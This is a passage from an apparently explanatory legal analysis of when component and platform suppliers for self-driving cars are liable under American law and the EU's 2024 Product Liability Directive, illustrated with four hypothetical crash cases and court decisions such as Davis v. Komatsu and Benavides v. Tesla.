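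- Many courts want very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. Delaware, whose law governs all three NVIDIA documents, is among the states that take this view. The indemnity in the IGX terms is very broad but does not mention NVIDIA's own negligence, so a robot maker could argue that it does not extend that far.

A large developer with its own lawyers can't safely rely on any of these, because it read or should have read the liability cap and could have asked for a higher one.

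### Public promises to pay

Some companies have publicly said they will take responsibility for their driving systems. Changing Lanes reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, accepts liability for how its system drives and acts as the legal operator everywhere it runs a service. It does so even in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet. An injured person therefore deals with one company, and Waymo can settle with its suppliers afterwards.

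Victims benefit when Waymo accepts liability for its system's driving, but the concession is limited. Waymo both develops and operates the system, so it would be the obvious defendant anyway. It can also still contest a claim by arguing, for example, that the other driver ran a red light.

Changing Lanes also credits this policy for Waymo never having lost a verdict like the one against Tesla. That comparison is weak because Waymo's cars have no human driver to share the blame. The Tesla in Florida had a driver who was supposed to be watching the road, and the jury gave him most of the blame.

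In March 2022, Road & Track reported that Mercedes-Benz would "accept full legal responsibility for the vehicle whenever Drive Pilot is active". Drive Pilot is the company's Level 3 system for private cars. An article by lawyers in Carrier Management (2022), an insurance trade publication, quoted the report and called the commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers and insurers.

Other reports from the time described a narrower acceptance of liability. According to Vehicle Dynamics International's *Mercedes to accept liability for automated driving incidents* (2022), Mercedes would accept liability for crashes in which its technology was directly at fault, but not for those in which the driver had failed in a duty of care. *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*, an article for British drivers, adds that the car gives the driver ten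 seconds' warning to take over when it reaches roadworks or bad weather. Mercedes does not accept responsibility for a crash after the handover, or for one caused by the driver failing to take over in time.

The contract, Mercedes-Benz USA's *Special Terms and Conditions for Mercedes-Benz DRIVE PILOT Subscription Services* (2024), is narrower still. It defines the person at the wheel as the "fallback-ready user", who must take over when the system prompts them. The company excludes many kinds of damages, including claims by third parties. Customers and their insurers also give up any claim against Mercedes for damage that the customer's own insurance covers. The terms replace all earlier statements between the two sides, so a customer might no longer be able to rely on the 2022 promise.

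Mercedes-Benz USA states at the end of its section on liability that these limits do not apply "in the event of death or personal injury". Changing Lanes leaves out that sentence when it cites the limits as proof that Mercedes only pretends to accept liability. A customer may have no claim against Mercedes for a wrecked car but would keep their claim for a broken leg. The arbitration requirement is in a different section, so it would still apply to an injured customer who hadn't opted out within 30 days of signing, but an injured pedestrian could go to court.

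Philip Koopman's criticism still holds after this correction. In a September 2023 post that Changing Lanes summarises, he argued that Mercedes had accepted only the liability for product defects that the law already imposes on it, and had not agreed to be liable for bad driving as a human driver would be.

The difference between proving a driver's negligence and proving a product defect could decide whether a victim gets paid. If a human runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's wrist, the cyclist needs a witness or a video. To show that Drive Pilot was defective, the cyclist may need engineers to examine the software and explain what a better design would have done, and for a $30,000 injury their fees could exceed the damages. According to AutoVision News, Koopman wants the manufacturer to be liable for an automated system's driving under the same standard as a human driver. Otherwise, he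 warns, the person in the car becomes a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails.

Mercedes's subscription terms for Drive Pilot contain no promise to indemnify a driver who is sued over a crash that happened while the system was in control.

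## When American law holds a component supplier liable

The pedestrian in the four test cases can sue the platform supplier directly, regardless of the supplier's contract with the developer. But the supplier can invoke the component parts doctrine, which governs when the maker of a part is liable for harm done by the finished product. The doctrine usually protects a company that sold a sound part to someone who then built a dangerous machine with it. Courts developed it in cases about furnaces, presses and valves, and the suppliers in those cases mostly knew far less about the finished machine than a platform supplier knows about a self-driving car.

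### The rule and the reasons for it

The standard wording is in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not a statute, and binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it. Drowota (2001), in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al*, adopted section 5 for the Tennessee Supreme Court and quoted its text. A supplier is liable for harm done by the finished product in two situations:

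- **Defective part:** the part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- **Substantial participation:** the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Like any other product, a part can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. A supplier can also be liable for a flawless part if it substantially participated in integrating that part into the design of the finished product. The injured person has to prove that participation, that the integration made the product defective, and that the defect caused the harm. A supplier that spent a year helping to design a car is therefore not liable for a crash with an unrelated cause.

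Drowota collected courts' reasons for the rule. If a maker of sound parts were liable for every machine containing them, it would have to hire experts in each customer's business to check designs it had no role in. One court thought the expense and the lost innovation would outweigh the benefit of giving injured people "an additional pocket" to collect from.

These reasons apply more strongly to a maker of memory chips than to a platform supplier, which already employs vehicle safety experts and analyses the hazards of a typical car before making a sale. But the platform supplier does not choose the roads the vehicle uses and may never see the developer's driving software.

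In 2001, Drowota found that every court to face the question had adopted the doctrine, but the results are harder to predict than this agreement suggests. Fischer (2002), a law professor, wrote that the cases often look confused and contradictory on the surface.

### The press line in Memphis

McArthur Davis worked at a Sharp factory in Memphis that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had supplied the six presses on his line. Another company, Orii, had drawn up the layout to Sharp's specifications and supplied the master controls and the robot that unloaded the last press.

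Each press had a light curtain, a safety device that stops the line when anything breaks an infrared beam. The unloading robot stood in the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. In September 1996, Davis reached through the disabled light curtain to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line from the master panel, and the press crushed Davis's hand. He lost three fingers and half of his thumb.

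Davis settled with Orii and continued his claim against Komatsu. The trial court ruled for Komatsu without a trial, because the press itself was not defective and the judge saw no evidence that Komatsu had helped design the line. After Tennessee adopted section 5, a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in *Davis v. Komatsu American Industries Corp* (Jones, 2001). The court pointed to two pieces of evidence: Komatsu had wired its presses to accept commands from Orii's controls, and a Komatsu technician testified that the two companies had discussed the connection before installation.

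The appeals court decided only that a jury could reasonably find Komatsu liable. Davis's expert had testified that nothing was wrong with the press until someone integrated it into the line. That testimony had hurt Davis's case when the only question was whether the press was defective, but it helped his case under section 5 because it attributed the danger to the integration.

The forklift software described earlier also switches off a machine's own protection so that the machine can work. A supplier of such software would be more exposed to liability than Komatsu, which had only made its presses compatible with someone else's controls.

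### How much participation is substantial

The official comments on section 5, which Tennessee also adopted, give examples of substantial participation. A supplier may participate substantially if it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps change the product's design so that the part will fit, or plays a large role in choosing the part that best suits the product. Building a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, nor is technical service or advice about the part by itself. The predictions below are based on those examples and start with the least involvement.

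A company that sells a standard processor and answers technical questions has not substantially participated in integrating it into the product. An Ohio-law case about Sensata, which supplied a switch for a vehicle's cruise control, supports this. According to the National Law Review, the problem arose only when the switch had constant electrical power and was mounted in a certain position, and the brake system had enough vacuum to flip a seal. The court applied the component parts doctrine in Sensata's favour, even though Sensata had taken part in discussions. Komatsu, by contrast, had not only talked to Orii but also wired its presses to suit Orii's controls.

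**Supplying a reference design.** A supplier that specifies a car's sensors, as NVIDIA does with Hyperion, comes close to helping the developer choose suitable parts for its product. But a reference design is meant for many cars, and the developer decides whether to follow it. The supplier's legal position weakens once its engineers adapt the design to a particular car. The supplier can hardly argue that it merely built to the buyer's specifications, because it wrote them.

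**Inspecting the integration.** A supplier that compares documents with a manual, as NVIDIA's Halos lab does, is probably providing a technical service. But if it objects to how the computer reports faults and suggests another way, and the developer redesigns the car accordingly, the supplier has helped modify the product to fit its part, which is one of the examples of substantial participation. An inspection lab therefore has some legal reason to report problems without proposing solutions, although proposals might make the car safer.

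**Co-developing the driving system.** When engineers from the supplier and the carmaker adapt driving software to a car together, as at NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz, a court would very likely find that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the software into the car. The injured person would still have to show that the combination of software and car was defective. She may not need this argument, since a supplier that writes the driving software is liable for defects in the software itself.

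### Dangers in other companies' parts

A self-driving car combines parts from many companies. A supplier is generally not liable just because it foresaw that another company's part would be dangerous.

Patrick O'Neil served on the aircraft carrier Oriskany from 1965 to 1967, where he supervised repairs that released asbestos dust. Nearly 40 years later he developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued Crane and Warren, which had supplied the ship's valves and pumps in 1943 or earlier. Some of that equipment originally contained asbestos seals, but the Navy had long since replaced them with seals from other companies.

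In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. A family had sued the makers of valves and pumps over asbestos in other companies' products. The family lost because nothing showed that the valves and pumps needed asbestos to work. By the same reasoning, a platform supplier has a strong defence if the developer adds a lidar of its own choice and the lidar fails.

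The court left open whether a manufacturer is liable when its product cannot work without a defective part, or when it specifies such a part. The injured person has a stronger argument in those cases. A platform that accepts only one model of radar would be closer to them than Crane's valves were.

In 2019, the US Supreme Court took a middle course in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, another case about Navy sailors and asbestos. The manufacturers had delivered much of their equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn of the danger if three things are true:

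- Its product requires the added part.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
- It has no reason to believe that the users will realise this.

A product can "require" a part because the product would be useless without it or because the manufacturer directs the buyer to add it. A list of compulsory sensors might therefore meet the first condition.

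*DeVries* is a maritime law decision, so state courts need not follow it in cases on land. Tennessee's highest court rejected a duty to warn in *Coffman*, a 2021 asbestos case in which end users had added the asbestos materials after the sale. According to the Tennessee State Courts, Justice Sharon Lee argued in dissent that a manufacturer has a duty to warn if it knows that its product needs another part to function and that adding the part will be dangerous. The majority's rule gives a supplier in Tennessee less reason to test its platform with other companies' sensors than Lee's would.

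### Warnings and expert buyers

The component parts doctrine protects a supplier only if the part itself is free of defects, and inadequate warnings count as a defect. A platform with an undisclosed limit may therefore be defective even if its hardware and code work as designed.

The doctrine also does not apply when the supplied product injures someone directly. Flavio Ramos worked for decades in a metal foundry and developed a lung disease, which he blamed on fumes from molten metal and dust from the materials used for moulds. The suppliers argued that they had only sold ingredients for other products. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (Cantil-Sakauye, 2016), the California Supreme Court rejected that defence because Ramos alleged that the materials themselves, used as their suppliers intended, had injured him, rather than a finished product made with them. If a platform computer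 catches fire on a developer's test bench and burns a technician, the supplier could expect a court to reject this defence too.

The ruling did not establish that the materials were defective. It also left open whether the suppliers could rely on the foundry to warn its workers. The court had dealt with that question shortly before in *Webb v. Special Electric*, about raw asbestos sold to the manufacturer Johns-Manville. A supplier can meet its duty to warn the eventual users if it satisfies two conditions:

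1. It warns its buyer adequately, or sells to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger.
2. It reasonably relies on that buyer to pass the warning on.

Lawyers call this the sophisticated intermediary defence. It suits platform suppliers in one respect, because a supplier can't warn pedestrians about a computer's temperature limit but can warn the developer, who can act on the warning.

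The word "specific" limits the defence. A developer with a thousand engineers certainly knows that software can mispredict pedestrians, but without disclosure from the supplier it may not know that this particular guardrail usually assumes people will wait at the kerb. A safety manual that states such limits plainly therefore protects the supplier as well as the public. The supplier's reliance on the customer must also be reasonable. A supplier that learns from fault reports that a customer keeps overheating its computers would have trouble arguing that it trusted the customer to follow the manual.

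### Whether software is a product

Section 5 applies to parts of products. If software is not a product, the pedestrian may have to prove that the supplier was negligent, which means getting evidence of how its engineers wrote and tested the code.

The Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible item sold for use or consumption. It also covers other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Software built into a computer or a car fits this definition easily, since the buyer gets a physical machine and the software is part of how it works. It is less clear whether software that a developer licenses separately and downloads is a product, because the supplier can argue that it is a service or information, and American courts have long been reluctant to apply product liability to information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), for instance,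 a federal appeals court held that a formula for assessing whether defendants could safely be released before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida reached the opposite conclusion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. That distinction favours robotaxi victims, because a late brake command is not an idea or expression.

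The judge also let the mother pursue Google as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its AI models into the app. The ruling applied the test from *Davis* to an AI supplier. The Florida Bar Journal's *The Buck Stops Here* had earlier asked whether Florida courts would accept section 5. But the judge ruled only on whether the claims could proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

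By 2026, courts were increasingly willing to treat software as a product, especially when the complaint was about how it functioned. A supplier that sells a driving computer with its operating system installed will probably lose if it argues that the software is not a product. Whether a separately downloaded update counts as a product may still depend on the state.

### A chip supplier in court: ZF-TRW

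A defect claim can reach several levels down a supply chain, as in the litigation over ZF-TRW's airbag control units. The unit reads the crash sensors and fires the airbags. It contains a chip from STMicroelectronics, the DS84, which processes the sensor signals. Vehicle owners allege that the chip is defective and can leave the airbags and seatbelts inactive in a crash. They have sued STMicroelectronics, ZF-TRW and six groups of carmakers together.

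*ZF-TRW Airbag Control Units*, a summary by Kessler Topaz, one of the law firms suing, reports more than 15 million vehicles and at least eight known deaths. The court denied "in large measure" the defendants' motions to dismiss the case. The summary does not break down that result by defendant, so it is unclear from the summary how the claims against the chipmaker fared.

Only carmakers have settled so far. Toyota's settlement, worth $78.5 million in cash and credits, won final approval in 2023, and Mitsubishi agreed to pay $8.5 million. The court gave preliminary approval to a settlement with Hyundai in April 2025, according to Keller Rohrback's *ZF-TRW Airbag Sensor Litigation*. In June 2026, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent another lawsuit to the judge overseeing the case, in its *In re* (2026) order.

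This class action is about failing to disclose a defect to people who bought or leased cars, so its settlements are a poor guide to what a chipmaker would owe an injured passenger. They do suggest that carmakers may pay first even when the alleged defect is in a chip made two levels below them in the supply chain.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The verdict against Tesla over the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, better illustrates how a jury weighs a design defect in driving software. George McGee was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car that Naibel Benavides and Dillon Angulo were standing beside.

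The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. CBT News reports that $19.5 million of that was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. McGee had already settled, and the $200 million in punitive damages was against Tesla alone.

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The victims argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot where the crash happened, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane.

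*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups in support of Tesla, objects that these features were not standard in 2019. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety functions, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms. The evidence on guardrails shows that false alarms are a serious concern, but they are a less persuasive argument against a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road.

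Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page listed the appeal as pending that summer, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December.

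The jury divided the fault only between a carmaker and a driver, so the 33% is no guide to how a carmaker and a platform supplier would share a loss.

### The four test cases under American law

In all four cases, the pedestrian can sue the developer, which made the finished vehicle. The California Supreme Court noted in *O'Neil* that a manufacturer's strict liability covers defects in parts supplied by others. Strict liability also protects bystanders as well as buyers. The component parts doctrine therefore affects only whether the pedestrian can also collect from the supplier, and gives the developer no defence.

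**Case A, the computer fault,** is her best case against the supplier. She would argue that the computer was defective in itself, no matter who integrated it. The supplier could reply that all computers fail occasionally and that a random fault within the specified rate is not a defect. She would answer that the monitors were there to catch such faults, and that a better design would have caught this one. If the chip departed from the supplier's own design, she would not need to prove that a better design existed.

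In **Case B**, the guardrail approves a dangerous path. The developer's driving model made the bad prediction, so the developer is the more obvious defendant. To win against the supplier, the pedestrian would probably need an expert to show that a feasible guardrail would have rejected the path without constantly braking for people who were going to wait. Her argument would resemble the one that succeeded in *Benavides*, and a reversal of that case would weaken it in Florida. If the supplier had tuned the guardrail to this developer's model, she could also argue substantial participation.

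**Case C, the overheated computer.** The supplier stated the temperature limit and the developer exceeded it, so the supplier will probably win. The pedestrian could challenge this by showing that the supplier's engineers had helped to design the compartment, which would bring the case close to *Davis*. She could also argue that the computer should have reported the heat and stopped the car before becoming too slow to brake it, because a supplier can foresee that customers will sometimes exceed a temperature limit.

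In **Case D, the faulty update**, the programming error is in the supplier's own code, so the supplier's part is defective. The supplier can't rely on a year of faultless operation, because the update was defective when the supplier released it. If the state does not treat a downloaded update as a product, the pedestrian can still claim negligence and ask what tests the supplier ran. The developer may share the fault if ordinary testing would have exposed the delay before the developer installed the update across the fleet.

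### A 70/30 split of $10 million

Suppose a jury in case B assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the supplier. If damages are $10 million, the developer's share is $7 million and the supplier's is $3 million.

Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect all $10 million from the supplier, which then has a $7 million claim against the developer. Florida generally requires her to collect each company's share from that company instead. If both companies can pay, each should end up bearing the same amount under either rule, unless an indemnity in their contract shifts the cost.

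The rules produce very different results if the developer is bankrupt and uninsured. Some states combine the rules. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole sum only if it is more than 50% at fault. In an ordinary California negligence case, each defendant is liable for all the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of the rest, such as pain and suffering. The table assumes that $4 million of the pedestrian's damages are economic losses.

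| Rule | What the supplier must pay | What the pedestrian loses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | Nothing |
| Payment by share | $3 million | $7 million |
| Texas rule | $3 million | $7 million |
| California rule for negligence | $5.8 million ($4 million plus 30% of $6 million) | $4.2 million |

A platform supplier with many small customers has good reason to check whether they are insured.

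## When European and British law holds a component supplier liable

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, so that point would not be in dispute if the accident in the four test cases happened in Munich. The directive also makes the platform supplier's liability depend mainly on whether its own component was defective.

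A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. This one covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, and an older directive from 1985 still governs earlier products. A developer that builds robotaxis only for its own taxi service also counts as a manufacturer.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or loss of property or data. Property used only for work is not covered. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim for her injuries, but an operator cannot use the directive to recover the price of a wrecked robotaxi.

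### Products, components and related services

The directive treats software as a product whether it is installed on a computer, downloaded or used through a cloud subscription. Its examples include operating systems, firmware and AI systems. A company that develops software is its manufacturer, and so is the provider of an AI system, as the EU AI Act defines "provider". Information, including e-books and "mere source code", is not a product.

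A component is any item, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected to it. The platform's computer, operating system and guardrail all qualify. A related service also qualifies. This is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Internet access is not a related service, but a car that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may be defective.

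Some of what a platform supplier sells probably falls outside these definitions. Simulation tools that run in a data centre are products but not part of the car. An inspection of the developer's documents is a service, and the directive does not apply to services as such. If the supplier's inspectors carelessly approved a bad design, the pedestrian would have to rely on national negligence law, as the French breast implant patients did against TÜV Rheinland.

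### When the component maker is liable

The maker of a component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if three things are true:

- The component was defective.
- The maker of the finished product built it in or connected it, or agreed to someone else doing so.
- The component made the finished product defective.

If someone adds a component without the product maker's agreement, the component maker may still be liable when the component is a product in its own right. For example, if an operator installs monitoring software in a robotaxi without the robotaxi maker's agreement and the software disables the brakes, a pedestrian hit by the robotaxi can claim against the software company.

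A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses (including some misuse), the effect of other products likely to be used with it, and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm or a guardrail, the court must also consider any failure to do so.

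Warnings protect a supplier less than they do in the United States. Under the directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a supplier cannot avoid liability by listing every known weakness in a manual.

Under the directive, a supplier is liable as a component maker only if its platform is defective, however much its engineers helped with the rest of the car. The directive has no equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation, which exposed the maker of a press that had no defect to liability in *Davis*. But a supplier that co-develops the driving software is a manufacturer of that software and is liable for its defects.

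A company can also become liable by presenting itself as the manufacturer, for instance by letting another firm put the company's trademark on a product. A "Halos Certified" label on a robot probably would not make NVIDIA liable in this way if the label clearly described an inspection, but a large NVIDIA logo with no explanation would be riskier.

### Who controls an updated or modified platform

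Normally a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence suits a maker of brake hoses, which has no influence over a hose after selling it. A software company can change its product every week, so the directive limits the defence by means of a concept called "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control in either of two situations:

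- It adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to someone else doing so.
- It is able to supply software updates, directly or through another company.

While a manufacturer has control, it cannot use the defence for defects that come from software, updates, related services or substantial modifications, or from the lack of an update that the product needs to stay safe.

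If the platform supplier sends an update that the developer installs in every car, the developer has control because it authorised the update, and the supplier has control of the platform because it can supply updates through the developer. Neither can avoid liability on the grounds that the car was safe when it was delivered.

A manufacturer may be liable for the consequences of not issuing an update, although the directive does not oblige anyone to issue one. If hackers find a new way to send false brake commands and the supplier never fixes the weakness, the supplier can be liable for the resulting crash. If it supplies a fix and the developer leaves it uninstalled for six months, the supplier can argue that installation was beyond its control, which the developer could hardly claim. But this argument applies only to dangers that arise later. If the defect was in the platform from the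 start, the developer's delay does not reduce what the supplier owes an injured pedestrian.

Control depends on whether a supplier is able to supply updates, regardless of whether it has a duty to. A supplier that announces the end of support may therefore remain in control while it can still send updates.

Suppose the developer makes the platform's guardrail less sensitive because the car keeps braking for no reason. If the supplier did not agree to the change, it can argue that the defect arose outside its control. The directive says that a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another product just by making it technically possible. By the same logic, a supplier that provides an adjustable setting has not approved every value a developer might choose. The argument fails if the supplier's engineers recommended the new value.

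Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and sells it or puts it into service becomes a manufacturer too. National or EU safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they do not, a modification is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it makes the product more dangerous or creates a different danger. The developer is already the manufacturer of the car, so this rule matters more to an operator. An operator that replaces the driving software with its own becomes liable as a manufacturer, except for damage from a part that the change did not affect.

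### The finished-product defence

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is "attributable to the design of that product" or to instructions from that product's maker. For example, a developer might tell the supplier to leave out a temperature alarm because the car will have its own. If the car's alarm then fails, the supplier can cite that instruction in its defence.

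The supplier has to prove this defence, whereas in America the pedestrian has to prove that the supplier participated substantially in the integration. The defence is weaker for a supplier that influenced the finished product's design. If the developer copied its sensor layout from the supplier's reference design, the supplier can't easily blame the developer for a blind spot in that layout.

It is unclear whether the directive's defence applies if the component and the car's design both contributed. Britain's Consumer Protection Act has a similar defence, but only for defects "wholly" due to the finished product's design or its maker's instructions. The directive omits that word, so a supplier might argue that partial blame is enough. Courts will probably resist this, because the directive's stated aim is to let injured people claim from both companies when a component is defective.

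A second defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the supplier knew. A supplier that keeps control of its software must also follow advances in that knowledge, because the relevant period continues until its control ends.

### Proving the defect

An injured person usually has no access to a car's logs or the supplier's test records, and courts in many European countries have had only limited powers to make the other side produce them. Under the directive, a claimant who shows the claim is plausible can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile a new document from its records, and a court can order it to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Requests must be proportionate, and courts can protect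 trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.

The duty applies to defendants, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the pedestrian sues only the developer, she may not get the supplier's records of how it tested a faulty update, so she has a good reason to sue both companies from the start.

She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions can help her. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

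- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

A car that lacks a legally required data recorder would come under the second heading, but a breach of ISO 26262 alone would not, because the standard is voluntary.

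The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robotaxi that drives into someone on a clear crossing may be comparable, but the car's malfunction does not show which component failed. This presumption therefore helps a claimant more against the developer than against the supplier.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if harm of that kind is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. She can show this difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

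### Collecting the money and passing on the cost

American states differ on joint and several liability, but the directive requires it throughout the EU. A supplier that is only partly responsible may therefore have to pay for the pedestrian's whole loss if the developer is bankrupt. The award in Munich might be very different from an American one, since each member state has its own rules for calculating damages.

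If a supplier is based outside the EU, as NVIDIA is, the pedestrian can also claim against the company that imported the component or against the supplier's authorised representative. If every liable company is insolvent, member states can choose to compensate victims through a special fund.

Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and national law can't cap it. A contractual cap might still be valid between the supplier and the developer, because the directive leaves recourse between companies to national law.

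In the invented contract described earlier, the supplier covers at most $2 million of the developer's losses. Suppose the platform's computer alone caused the accident. If the pedestrian collects $10 million from the developer, the supplier reimburses the developer for $2 million. If she collects from the supplier, it pays all $10 million and has little chance of recovering any of that from a developer that did nothing wrong. Her choice of defendant can shift $8 million from one company to the other, unless the contract also deals with claims against the supplier.

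A special rule for small software firms lets a developer that builds their software into its product agree by contract not to recover from them any compensation it has paid. The firm must have been small when it put the software on the market, which under the EU's definition means fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. These figures include linked companies, so a large supplier can't use a tiny subsidiary to qualify. An injured pedestrian can still sue the small firm for the full amount, even if the developer has signed such a waiver.

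The directive probably leaves national law to decide whether a larger supplier can obtain such a waiver. But because the directive mentions only small firms, a developer might argue that a larger supplier cannot, so a supplier that relies on a cap should check the law in each country.

### Open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and posting code in a public repository does not by itself count as commercial. A company that builds such code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. If volunteers write a program with a dangerous error and a robot maker builds it into a warehouse robot, an injured worker can claim against the robot maker but not, under the directive, against the volunteers. The same applies to Linux inside a commercial operating system such as Halos Core.

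An open safety blueprint from a chip company is a harder case. NVIDIA's forklift software, for example, helps customers use NVIDIA's computers. A company can supply a product commercially without charging for it, so a court could well decide that giving away software to promote hardware is a commercial activity. The supplier might argue that it published only sample source code, which is information, or that it had warned against production use. The first argument is weak if the download includes executable programs, and warnings alone do not cure a defect.

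Either way, a robot maker or integrator that builds the blueprint into a commercial product is liable to anyone the product injures, and it may have nobody to recover the money from. It should test free safety software at least as thoroughly as software it has paid for.

### The four test cases in Munich

Suppose the car and the platform both reached the market in 2027. If the car was defective, the developer is liable as its manufacturer in all four cases, and it cannot avoid liability by blaming a component it chose to install. Whether the supplier is also liable depends on the case.

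In case A, the supplier will probably be liable, as in America. It might argue that the computer's chip was sound on delivery and wore out later, a defence that remains available for hardware because the exceptions cover software, services and modifications. But the monitors were there to catch such faults, and their weakness was present from the start. The pedestrian has an easier task than in America because she can demand the fault records and does not have to prove that a better design was feasible.

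The difference is larger in Case B, where she has a better chance in Munich than under American law. She may not need the expert evidence of a better guardrail that an American court would probably require. She can argue that a guardrail exists to prevent collisions and failed to prevent this one. If the technical proof is excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely. The supplier can still win by showing that no guardrail could reasonably catch every wrong prediction, and a better product on the market would not prove that this one was defective.

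In case C, where the computer overheated, the developer is probably solely liable in both America and the EU, and the pedestrian's arguments against the supplier are much the same. The main difference arises if the supplier's engineers helped to design the hot compartment. That could be enough to make the supplier liable in America, but under the directive the pedestrian would still have to prove that the computer was defective, or turn to national negligence law.

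In case D, the supplier is almost certainly liable for its faulty update. The update is certain to count as a product, whereas in some American states this is uncertain. The developer is also liable, even if no ordinary test would have revealed the delay, unless it can show that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

### Where the new rules are in force

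Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and many will be late. The law firm guide Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gave the position less than four months before the deadline:

| Progress by about August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
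| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The Bundestag scheduled its vote on Germany's new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, as the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the law applies from 9 December. At least four countries will therefore be ready on time, and others with drafts may have followed since August.

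In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A pedestrian in Madrid could therefore temporarily have fewer rights than one in Munich.

National laws may also differ permanently on a few points. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have proposed an easier test for the presumption in technically difficult cases. The directive does not clearly permit this, so the courts may have to decide.

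Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December. In May 2026, the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the wording to "after 8 December".

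### Older cars and the 1985 directive

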